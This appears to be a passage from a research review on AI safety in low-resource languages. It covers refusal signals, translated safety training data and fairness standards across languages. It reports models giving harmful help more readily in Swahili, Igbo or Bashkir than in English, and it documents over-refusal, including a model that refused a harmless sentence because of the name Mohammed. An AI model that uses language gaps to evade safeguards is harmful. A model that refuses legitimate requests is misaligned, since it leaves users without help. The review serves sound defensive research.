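The table gives the results for literal translations in three of the models. Each figure is how far harmful requests shift the model in the English direction, as a percentage of the shift they cause in English. A negative figure means they shift it the opposite way.

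| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama is above 10%. The figures for the culturally adapted requests differed from those for the literal translations by about three points at most. Most of the signal was therefore already lost in the literal translations, before cultural differences could play a part.

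The retained component can be small even when the AUC is high. Suppose harmful requests score on average 100 points above harmless ones in English but only 6 points above them in Twi, a retained component of 6%. If the scores of individual Twi requests vary by about a point, the 6-point difference separates the two groups almost perfectly. If they vary by 20 points, the groups overlap almost completely. The retained component measures only the size of the shift, while the AUC measures how well the groups separate. Aziz and colleagues also found that scores shrink in low-resource languages, so the two studies largely agree on this point.

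The negative figures are harder to reconcile. If harmful requests score below harmless ones on average, the AUC should normally be below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found values far above that for Swahili and Amharic in models from the same families. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference, because they took their Qwen readings at layer 15 and the other study took its readings at layer 16. The other study used only English to define the direction, but this is also unlikely to matter, because Balani and Panda's classifier also learned only from English and worked well on easy requests in both languages.

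Differences between the requests are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues mostly used blunt instructions to do something harmful, while Do-Not-Answer consists of questions, many of them milder. On the Indonesian requests, their classifier did worst on subjects such as privacy and misleading information, where the wording is less obviously harmful. If models rely partly on alarming words, milder questions should produce a weaker signal.

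The study also estimated how likely the models were to refuse from the probability of standard phrases such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average was about 1%, and only 0.2% in Swahili. This measure almost certainly misses many refusals. In Aziz and colleagues' test, where a judge read complete answers, Llama refused 39% of harmful Swahili requests and Qwen 23%. The two studies used different requests, which could explain part of the gap between their results, but hardly all of it.

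Both studies nevertheless favour the view that models recognise harm and fail to act on it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* describes Mistral answering a harmful Swahili request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, which is good evidence that it understood the request. The paper also argues that models understand the requests, citing a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1 between the shifts produced by literal and adapted versions. This evidence is weaker because the researchers subtracted the same safe requests from both versions, so the shifts could look alike even if the model understood neither. Unlike Aziz and colleagues, they also did not alter the signal to see whether refusals changed.

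### Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian

Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that models use nearly the same internal direction for refusal in every language in which they are reliably safe, but Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in their study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more low-resource languages on Qwen 2.5 14B. The separation score in the table measures how cleanly the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests form two groups, and higher is better.

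| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Ivanova calls the first figure compliance, but it includes every answer that WildGuard, a safety filter, did not identify as a refusal. Some of these answers may be gibberish, and others may be refusals in Bashkir or Tajik that WildGuard missed. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages tested, checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

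The number of speakers doesn't explain the order. Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian, and Yoruba has more than either. Belarusian may benefit from its closeness to Russian, which has abundant text. Tajik is also close enough to Persian for their speakers to understand each other, and the smaller Qwen model in Aziz and colleagues' test refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian. But Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian the Arabic one, which may prevent the model from applying what it learned in Persian to Tajik.

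The model separates harmful from harmless requests poorly in Bashkir and Tajik, which suggests that it has trouble recognising harm in those languages. But it can still refuse in them. When Ivanova strengthened the English refusal signal, the share of requests not refused fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The signal worked much better in Belarusian, where harmful and harmless requests are easier to tell apart and the share fell from 25% to 1%.

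The layer researchers measure also affects what they find. Ivanova took the main readings at layer 30, where the Bashkir refusal direction had almost nothing in common with the English one. The Bashkir and English directions were more alike at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions were more alike at layers 20 to 25. Researchers who read only one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a language has no signal. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds that languages share safety signals most in a model's middle layers, though the signals are strongest in other layers. It also finds that sharing breaks down in models that closely tie their representation of safety to the language of the request. This could help explain why Llama retained much more of the English signal in Swahili than Mistral or Qwen did.

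Each layer of a model is made up of small units called neurons. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies the neurons that contribute to refusal both in English and in another language. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language*, research of this kind has found that these shared neurons make up less than 0.3% of the total. Safe behaviour in many languages may therefore depend on a very small part of the model.

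### Understanding the request

A model might also fail at an earlier step, by not understanding the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether models understood translated harmful requests. Four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, failed to understand many of the requests in the study's four lower-resource languages (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole).

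This seems to conflict with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found, since both studies include Swahili and Llama 3.1 8B. But a model needs much less understanding to detect that a request mentions explosives than to work out what the user wants to do with them. Balani and Panda's results fit this explanation, because their classifier did badly exactly where the subject alone did not reveal the answer. Small models, then, often recognise a dangerous subject but do not reliably recognise a dangerous request, so neither side of the dispute is quite right about them.

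More capable models have a different problem. Nawal and colleagues gave ten models harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant web page. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then help or refuse. Because the pages directly supported the harmful goal, the rates below are higher than they would be for ordinary requests. The commercial models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all four.

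| Models and outcome | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models: opened the page | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Small open models: harmful answer after opening it | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Commercial models: opened the page | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |
| Commercial models: harmful answer after opening it | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

Both groups opened the page more often when the request was not in English. The small models then gave fewer harmful answers, largely because they misunderstood the request or couldn't write a usable reply. When Nawal and colleagues required the small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% of the non-harmful answers the researchers checked were real refusals.

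The commercial models gave more harmful answers outside English. They opened pages for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo, but for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages. Among requests for which a model opened the page in both languages, the harmful answer rate was still 19 to 39 percentage points higher outside English, so a different mix of requests doesn't fully explain the increase.

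Too little safety training outside English, especially in the use of tools such as web pages, is a more likely cause than a shortage of raw text. A shortage does not explain the results in Chinese well, because Chinese has plenty of text. The commercial models must also have understood many of these requests, or they could not have given harmful help.

Models can also understand harmful language and still repeat it in English. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested five models on 53 slurs. The models showed that they understood 89% of the slurs in Bangla and 97% in English, but they repeated 93% in each language. A developer who compared only the repetition rates would find no language gap, even though the safeguard was failing in both.

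The developers of the commercial models could check whether the models recognised the harm in the requests they helped with. They could compute the harmfulness score in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo for both harmful requests and harmless ones that closely resemble them. If the score separated the two kinds of request well in Chinese but not in Igbo, the developers would need to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing in Chinese, and improve the models' understanding of Igbo.

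## Does translated training data close the gap?

Translated training data closes part of the gap. Small open models trained on translated safety examples give far fewer unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali and Swahili, but some also refuse more harmless questions. In a study of Hausa, no version of the model learned to write the language well.

### Why developers translate, and what gets lost

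Developers already have large collections of English safety examples, and software can translate them cheaply into dozens of languages. The alternative is to pay native speakers to write and grade harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes this as costly, too slow to keep up with model releases, and rare at scale in low-resource languages. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) turned an English collection into 386,661 examples in nine languages without human annotators.

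Some of the losses are plain errors. In an English answer warning a parent that some cold syrups contain paracetamol, a translator could render "cold syrups" as "chilled syrups". Standard translation software also corrupts web addresses and computer code. It can soften harmful language in safety data, so an answer meant as a bad example no longer looks bad.

Other translations are correct but unnatural. *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German request for Thanksgiving dishes. The answer lists American food if the translator leaves "Thanksgiving" in English, but suggests bread, fruit and potato dishes if the request uses *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival.

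American details can also survive translation. An answer that gives a distressed user the number of an American helpline is little use in Nigeria, even in good Hausa. Translation also can't add what the English data lacks, such as questions about whether a local herbal remedy is safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe.

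### How much does local adaptation add?

Joshi and colleagues at Nvidia used their data to train a safety filter. Before translating, they had a model replace the names, places, foods and festivals in culturally specific examples with local ones. Other models then checked that no example had changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse.

Nvidia's earlier filter, trained only on English, had an average F1 score of 64.2 across nine languages. A filter trained on plain translations scored 81.7, a gain of 17.5 points, and one trained on adapted translations scored 82.8, about one point more. Most of the tests were not designed around local harms, which may hide some of the benefit of adaptation. But even on requests that Joshi and colleagues had adapted themselves, adaptation added less than one point. None of the nine languages has as little available text as Swahili or Hausa.

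An assistant has to write text, not just sort it as a filter does. Mora and colleagues, most of them at Cohere, studied ordinary requests rather than safety, translating 10,000 real user requests into each of 12 European languages, including Welsh, Basque and Latvian. A model then rewrote the translations to sound natural, or also adapted them to the local culture. The same model answered every version, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on each set. The last two columns show how often a judge model preferred answers from the models trained on rewritten translations to those from the model trained on plain translations.

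| Training requests | Global MMLU | Preferred on difficult requests | Preferred on creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5% | – | – |
| Made natural | 53.1% | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| Culturally adapted | 57.9% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

Adaptation seems to matter more here than it did for the filter. But it also raised scores on a mathematics test from 56% to 66%, and adding references to local festivals is unlikely to explain that gain. The rewriting may have improved the requests in other ways, such as by making them more detailed.

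A model did the adapting in both experiments, so neither compares translations with text people wrote from scratch. The closest evidence on safety comes from Singapore, where many people mix English with other languages. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that adding plain translations to the training data made a local safety filter worse.

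Translating into English instead has mixed results. A developer with only an English reward model could translate each answer into English and score the translation. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), this made the trained model worse in every language tested except English. But Bell and colleagues (2025) detected toxic text better in most low-resource languages by translating it into English first. Translation probably preserves whether a sentence is abusive more often than it preserves the small differences that make one answer better than another.

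### The Hausa study

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested how much translation quality matters. They used Google Translate to translate 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection in which each request has two answers with safety labels. People then corrected 3,000 of the translations by fixing the grammar, restoring harmful meanings that the software had softened, adjusting the formality and replacing Western details. The other 7,000 stayed as they were.

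The researchers also dropped four categories of harm, including privacy violations and white-collar crime, because they considered them irrelevant to Hausa speakers. That judgment is hard to accept, since Hausa speakers also have private information and employers.

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the corrected examples alone and on all 10,000, first with supervised training and then with preference training. The test had 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests in Hausa, and Google's Gemini graded the answers. Helpfulness and fluency are scored out of 100, with half marks for partly helpful answers and for understandable but awkward Hausa.

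| Version | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness on harmless requests | Fluency on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Supervised, 3,000 corrected | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Supervised, all 10,000 | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Supervised and preference, 3,000 corrected | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Supervised and preference, all 10,000 | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

All five versions scored 100% for refusing harmful requests, so these scores can't be used to compare them. Gemini counted any harmless reply as safe, and most of the original model's replies were too garbled to harm anyone. That model replied in Chinese to one question about a millet dish.

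Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches a model how to refuse fluently, while preference training teaches it when to refuse. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful because preference training returned almost every figure to its starting value. In the paper's examples, the preference-trained versions repeat the original model's garbled Hausa and its lapses into Chinese. Preference training, or a fault in how the researchers set it up, seems to have undone the supervised training.

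The helpfulness scores also don't fit the refusal rates. If a model refused 11% of harmless requests and every other answer earned at least half marks, it would score at least 44.5, not 25.5. The fluency scores are more convincing, but fluent answers were not always right. For example, the best version described the millet dish as an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer helpful.

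Quantity mattered more than quality in supervised training. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations cut wrongful refusals from 81 to 49 of the 200 harmless requests and made the model's Hausa more fluent. Adding uncorrected translations made little difference in preference training. Lemofouet and colleagues think this is because each uncorrected pair consisted of two safe answers, which teach a model little about what to refuse.

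But the study didn't compare 3,000 corrected examples with 3,000 uncorrected ones, so it can't show how much the corrections helped. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Paul and colleagues (2025) found that 40,000 Hindi translations filtered for quality worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The two results are compatible, because a developer with a few thousand examples may need more of almost any kind, while one with 200,000 may gain more by removing the bad ones.

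### Examples in one language or twelve

Developers could skip translation if safe behaviour carried over well from English. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether it does, using preference training on 2,889 pairs of answers per language, each containing a refusal and a harmful answer. Like RefusEU's test questions, these pairs were not translations. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests, and varied the training languages. The table gives average unsafe response rates in the six languages they class as low-resource.

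| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own version, for comparison | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All twelve languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

After English-only training, the large model gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of harmful questions in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since the twelve-language set was twelve times as large.

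The small model did better when trained on English alone than on all twelve languages, but it became much less likely to reply in the user's language. The rate fell by nearly 40 percentage points in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, and a refusal in English serves a Slovenian speaker poorly even though it protects them.

Even with equal amounts of data, examples in the user's own language did not always work better than English ones for the small model. After training only on Latvian, the model gave unsafe responses 8.1% of the time in Latvian, compared with 6.2% after training only on English. English examples also worked better in Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian, though not in Czech or Slovenian. A model that reads Latvian poorly may learn less from a Latvian example than from an English one.

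The preferred answer in every training pair was a refusal, so the models may have learned to refuse harmless questions too. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure this.

### Harmful questions with harmless twins

*How I Aligned Your Model* addresses this by giving the model harmless questions that closely resemble harmful ones. Its pipeline turns each English question into a template with blanks, translates the template, and fills the blanks with harmful, harmless or locally specific terms. It produced about 1.8 million questions in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones.

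The researchers trained four small models on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, then used preference training on answers the models had written themselves. The table gives results on a separate test in 60 languages. Olmo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: supervised | Unsafe: both stages | Wrongful refusals: before | Wrongful refusals: supervised | Wrongful refusals: both stages |
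|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless questions. Llama became much safer and refused only slightly more harmless questions, but Olmo refused seven times as many as before. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

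Training also made the models worse at mathematics. Llama's score on a test of school problems fell from 84.0 to 68.5. The researchers suspect the ordinary examples in the mixture were not good enough.

Local terms exposed failures that translation missed. The researchers compared versions of a question that differed only in whether their blanks were filled with general or local terms. When only one version drew an unsafe answer, it was the local one about 45% of the time. This is a good reason to include local terms in tests, but it is unclear whether they also improve training, because the researchers did not train separate models with and without them.

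### Training the pathways that languages share

The methods described so far change the training data. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, also chose which parts of the model to train. For each language, they found the neurons that contribute most to refusals and excluded those that matter equally for ordinary requests. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the neurons tend to be active together on harmful requests or if changing one changes the other. They call the linked neurons a safety pathway.

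The English pathway partly overlaps with those of other languages. Disabling the shared links in Llama 3.1 8B raised its unsafe response rate in other languages from 31% to 53%, while disabling the same number of random links left it at 31%.

They then translated harmful English requests and their refusals into other languages and trained on both, but changed only the parameters on the English pathway, which make up less than 1% of the model. Their analysis of why this should help a language such as Swahili comes down to one approximation:

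Change in Swahili error ≈ −η × (g_English · g_Swahili + α × |g_Swahili|²)

The error is how far the model is from giving the safe answers in the training data. Each g is a gradient, which describes how the error in that language changes with the shared parameters. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each training step, and α is the weight given to the Swahili examples. The first term is positive if the changes that help in English also help in Swahili. If they don't, the second term, which comes from the translated examples, can still reduce the Swahili error.

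The next table gives unsafe response rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail. *MPO* (2025) is a rival method that trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in its best one.

| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary supervised | 12.7% | 9.8% | 31.4% | 31.8% | 39.4% |
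| *MPO* | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% |
| Shared pathways | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 10.8% | 5.7% |

The gap between English and Swahili fell from 23 percentage points to about four, only partly because of which pathways were trained. In a wider test on 12 languages, training random pathways cut Llama's average rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, and training the chosen ones cut it to 5.0%, so most of Llama's gain came from the training examples. For Gemma 2 9B, training random pathways helped little, but LoRA, a common way to train a small set of added parameters, worked as well as training the chosen pathways.

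Adding translated examples improved safety, though much of the improvement came from English examples alone. Gemma's average rate of unsafe responses on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with English examples, and to 2.3% with translated ones. The rate also fell in languages left out of training, from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali and from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. The paper's tables give different figures for how safe Qwen3 8B was before training, so its gains are uncertain.

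Miao and colleagues checked for wrongful refusals with XSTest and conclude that their method does not cause them. The refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but it rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3, or about ten more of XSTest's 250 harmless questions. XSTest is in English, and Miao and colleagues do not mention translating it. The multilingual part of the check used exam questions, which rarely sound dangerous, so it is weak evidence of whether the trained models would answer a Swahili-speaking parent who asks how much paracetamol is too much.

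The size of the Swahili gain is less certain than the table suggests. GPT-4o graded the answers, and a second judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with it on 97% of English answers but only 65% of Swahili ones. Still, both judges rated the models safer with the method.

### Comparing the remedies

The rates below come from different tests, so they are better for seeing what each method changed than for ranking the methods. The Hausa row is for Qwen 2.5 7B, the second row is for Llama 3.1 70B, and the last two are for Llama 3.1 8B.

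| Remedy | Unsafe responses | Wrongful refusals | Data per language | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on Hausa translations | Not measurable | 9.6% to 24.5% | 10,000 examples | 7B |
| Preference training in 12 languages | 0.8%, against 4.4% for Meta's version | Not measured | 2,889 pairs | 8B and 70B |
| Templates with harmless twins | 15.9% to 2.0% | 4.5% to 5.3% | About 40,000 generated questions available | 7B and 8B |
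| Shared pathways | 34.9% to 4.6% | 6.4% to 4.0%, in English | Translations, number not given | 8B and 9B |

The evidence on both kinds of refusal is strongest for templates, because the researchers measured both in dozens of languages. Templates also need the most data, but models generate it, so the main human work is checking samples.

Other methods need less data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses XSafety's 2,800 questions per language but needs no written answers in the target language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reduces harmful answers by editing a model's parameters directly, without retraining, and works best in combination with *MPO*. In models that read both images and text, *One Anchor for All* (2026) uses only English examples to train neurons shared between languages. Another repair uses only 32 harmful and 32 harmless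 examples. Having a model reason in English needs no new data, though the benefits found so far concern sycophancy.

Except for the preference training, researchers have tested the remedies in the table only on open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Mora and colleagues' assistant and Nvidia's filter are also about that size. Results from such models may not hold for larger ones. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment, the small Llama was safer in low-resource languages after English-only training than after training in all twelve languages, but the large Llama was far less safe.

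## Is unequal treatment by language unfair?

Unequal treatment by language is often unfair, but people can disagree about which speakers are treated unfairly. For example, an assistant may be equally safe in two languages but much more useful in one. Some differences are defensible because they suit a language's speakers, or because removing them would leave some users worse off and nobody better off.

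### Five standards of parity

Suppose researchers send an assistant the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in three languages and count how many it refuses in each language.

| Language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 5 |

Alignment parity has at least five definitions, which disagree about these results.

| Standard | What it requires | Who has a complaint |
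|---|---|---|
| Equal refusal of harmful requests | The same unsafe response rate in every language | Speakers of C |
| Equal wrongful refusal | The same refusal rate for harmless requests in every language | Speakers of B |
| Equal usefulness | Equally good help with harmless requests in every language | Speakers of B, judging by refusals alone |
| A minimum floor | A fixed standard that every language must meet, with differences allowed above it | Depends on the floor |
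| Priority to the worst served | Improvements that go first to the language with the worst service | Speakers of B or C, depending on how bad each error is |

Equal usefulness also depends on answer quality. If 80 answers to harmless requests were complete and correct in A, 65 in B and 50 in C, the assistant would be least useful in C, even though it refuses less in C than in B. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) gives an exact version of this standard, in which a model is fair if its error is the same in every language.

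If the minimum standard is to refuse at least 80 harmful requests and at most 10 harmless ones, both B and C fail. If it allows up to 30 harmless requests to be refused, only C fails.

Giving priority to the worst-served speakers requires comparing the harm of unsafe answers with that of wrongful refusals. If both errors count equally, speakers of C come first, because the assistant makes 55 errors in C, 35 in B and 15 in A. But those totals assume that people make as many harmful requests as harmless ones. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests in each language, speakers of C get 40 more unsafe answers than speakers of B and 1,980 fewer wrongful refusals. Speakers of B are then the worst served unless an unsafe answer is more than about 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Instructions for a bomb are surely that bad, but a little too much detail about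 a recreational drug may not be.

A wrongful refusal hurts the person who asked, while an unsafe answer often hurts someone else, who may not speak C or use the assistant.

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, compared several such standards for choosing between models. They found that researchers usually pick the model with the best average score, without defending that choice. They discuss two models, both much older than today's assistants, that averaged 72.6 and 72.3 at labelling parts of speech. In its worst language, the first scored only 15.9, while the second scored 43.1. Choudhury and Deshpande prefer the second kind of model, following the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. They also advise checking unusually low scores before applying any standard, because a single bad test set could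 otherwise determine which model is chosen.

### Equal service and what it costs

A parent who asks about paracetamol in Swahili needs the right dose as much as one who asks in English. Both use the same product, and the Swahili speaker may pay more for the answer because the tokenizer splits Swahili into more tokens. Worse help in Swahili looks unfair unless there is a good reason for it.

Researchers call such a gap a quality-of-service harm, which means that a system works less well for some groups than for others. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that safeguards can cause this harm. They gave Meta's Llama 2 chat models harmless sentences to complete and varied the name in each. The largest model refused 44% of the time. It suggested an art class when the sentence was about John signing up the children for an activity,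 but when the name was Mohammed, it refused on the grounds that it should not encourage violence. A standard toxicity filter flagged none of the models' replies, because the refusals were polite.

All the sentences were in English, and Llama 2 is long out of date, so the study doesn't show how current assistants treat speakers of other languages. But a safeguard that reacts to a name could also react to a language, and a developer who measured only toxicity would miss it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such gaps can lead to unequal wages as people come to rely on these models at work.

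The obvious objection to treating languages equally is cost. If it costs $1 million to train and test an assistant properly in one language, that is two cents per user for a language with 50 million users, but $20 per user for one with 50,000. A company that spent the same on every language might help far fewer people than one that started with the most widely used languages.

Political philosophers have faced a similar problem with schools and public services. *Equality Amongst Speakers of English* (Shorten and Morales-Gálvez, 2026) describes Alan Patten's proposal that governments support languages in proportion to their number of speakers, with modest support for small ones. Applied to AI, this would justify spending less on Bashkir than on Bengali, but not how little Bengali gets now. According to *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025),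 Bengali and English have comparable numbers of native speakers, but English has thousands of times more resources for language technology.

Proportional support also suits some features better than others. Speakers of a small language can reasonably wait longer for a voice mode or a good poetry tutor. But a suicidal person is in just as much danger when few people speak their language, which is a reason to set a minimum standard for safety even where full equality costs too much. Meeting that standard also seems to be getting less expensive, since some of the repairs researchers have tried on small models need only a few dozen examples, or data that other models generate.

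### National origin and poverty

People rarely choose their first language, which depends mostly on where they grew up and who raised them. Worse service in Swahili therefore mainly affects people from East Africa, whatever the company intended. A bank that gave worse advice to customers from Tanzania would be discriminating by national origin, and an AI assistant that gives worse advice to everyone who writes in Swahili has much the same effect.

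Many of these people are also poor. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that training data over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries, and *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that companies build AI mainly for high-income markets. As a result, the people with the least access to a doctor or lawyer may also get the worst help from the AI they use instead.

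However, language is only a rough guide to poverty. Slovenia and Latvia are fairly rich, yet the small Llama model gave far more unsafe answers in Slovenian and Latvian than in English. Speakers of these languages have as good a claim to equal service as anyone, but not the additional claim that poorer people have.

A developer could reply that imperfect help is better than none. If the nearest clinic is a day's journey away, a parent may be better off with an answer that leaves out the warning about cold syrups than with no answer. Choudhury and Deshpande call this kind of view libertarian, because it accepts gaps between languages as long as speakers of every language benefit.

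The reply works only if the help is better than nothing. A confident answer with the wrong dose is worse than no answer, and the parent can't tell whether the dose is right. Choudhury and Deshpande cite a 2020 study by Wu and Dredze, which found that in the 30% of languages with the least training text, using an early multilingual model gave worse results than using no pretrained model. Current assistants are far better, but a company still has to test whether its assistant helps people in a given language, and should tell users of that language if it is unreliable.

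The developer has a point about incentives. A rule of strict equality would penalise a company for offering an assistant that is good in English and adequate in Swahili, but not a company that offers one only in English. Swahili speakers could lose a useful product as a result. A minimum standard avoids most of this problem, because the company can offer the assistant in Swahili as soon as it is safe and accurate enough to do more good than harm.

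### The burden of using English

Users can sometimes avoid worse service by writing in English, but only if they know it. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez cite a common estimate that learning an additional language takes about 10,000 hours, or nearly seven years at four hours a day. A parent who needs advice tonight about a feverish child doesn't have that time. Even people who have learned English may struggle to describe a symptom or a family quarrel precisely.

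The best-known theory of linguistic justice comes from the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who supports the spread of English because it lets people communicate and organise cheaply across borders. But Van Parijs (2011), in *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the World*, identifies three injustices that come with it:

- Native speakers benefit from other people's effort to learn English without sharing the cost.
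- They gain opportunities because their language has become more valuable.
- The privileged position of English denies equal respect to the languages that other people identify with.

The second and third apply fairly directly to AI. An assistant that writes better job applications in English than in other languages gives English speakers another advantage, and one that works properly only in English treats other languages as second-rate.

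The free-riding argument is harder to apply. In *Tackling the Anglophone's Free Ride* (2007), Van Parijs proposes that each group should pay for a common language in proportion to how much it benefits. *On the Permissibility of Free-Riding on the Global Lingua Franca* replies that free-riding is unfair only when people cooperated to produce the shared benefit, and that English speakers are not free-riding unfairly in this sense. With AI, speakers of other languages also gain from work that developers did for English speakers, because safety training in English often makes a model safer in other languages. English speakers may still owe others something, but for reasons other than free-riding on the assistant.

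Unequal AI assistance may be unfair even to people who can easily switch to English. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez argue that people suffer linguistic domination when others can routinely make them switch languages and feel little pressure to learn theirs. On this view, if a Dutch academic gets slightly worse help in Dutch, the wrong is that the academic has to adapt, even if asking again in English takes only seconds.

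That argument is more convincing for a school or clinic than for an optional app with several competitors. But schools and clinics are adopting AI, and their students and patients may not have a choice. Switching languages can also make the problem worse. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that when wrongful refusals push people into another language, they write less in their own, which leaves developers with less data to improve AI in that language.

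### A weakness in one language can hurt everyone

If an assistant helps someone who asks in language C to build a bomb, the bomb may kill people who speak only A. Lucas and colleagues argue that AI systems are "only as safe as their weakest linguistic channels". Speakers of A therefore have a selfish reason to want the assistant to be safe in C, and companies may find this reason more persuasive than an appeal to fairness.

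However, this argument covers only protection and doesn't help the speakers of B, who face 25 wrongful refusals in a hundred. A company could even satisfy it by refusing almost everything in C, which would leave those speakers with little use for the assistant. Yoon and colleagues describe a double penalty, in which speakers of the same language get both weaker protection and less useful answers. Refusing almost everything would remove the first penalty but make the second worse. Lucas and colleagues accordingly treat wrongful refusal as a separate measure of fairness.

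### Levelling down

An assistant could also reach parity by getting worse in English. If it refused only 50 harmful requests in A and B, as it does in C, it would meet the standard of equal refusal, but more people would get hurt and speakers of C would gain nothing. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

This objection is a good reason not to make equality the only goal. Choudhury and Deshpande raise a milder version, warning that insisting on equal accuracy can lead to a model that is less accurate overall. Giving priority to the worst-served speakers avoids the problem, because making the assistant worse in language A does nothing for speakers of language C.

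One reply comes from relational egalitarians, who, as Shorten and Morales-Gálvez describe them, care about unequal shares because of how they affect people's standing with one another. If everyone knows that a product works better in English, speakers of other languages may come to see their own languages as inferior. This gives some reason to narrow a gap even when nobody gets better answers as a result, though hardly a reason to narrow one by helping people make bombs in English.

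The objection also does not apply when making one group worse off makes another better off. Early multilingual models often did slightly worse in the best-supported languages because they had to learn so many others. If refusals of harmful requests fell from 90 to 88 in A and rose from 50 to 80 in C, speakers of A would lose a little protection and speakers of C would gain a lot. That change would be an improvement under most of the five standards, but not under a floor of 90.

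Results for some Grok and Qwen models show English speakers getting worse service than speakers of some other languages. Any principle against giving Swahili speakers worse service also applies to English speakers in these cases.

### Whose norms should an assistant follow?

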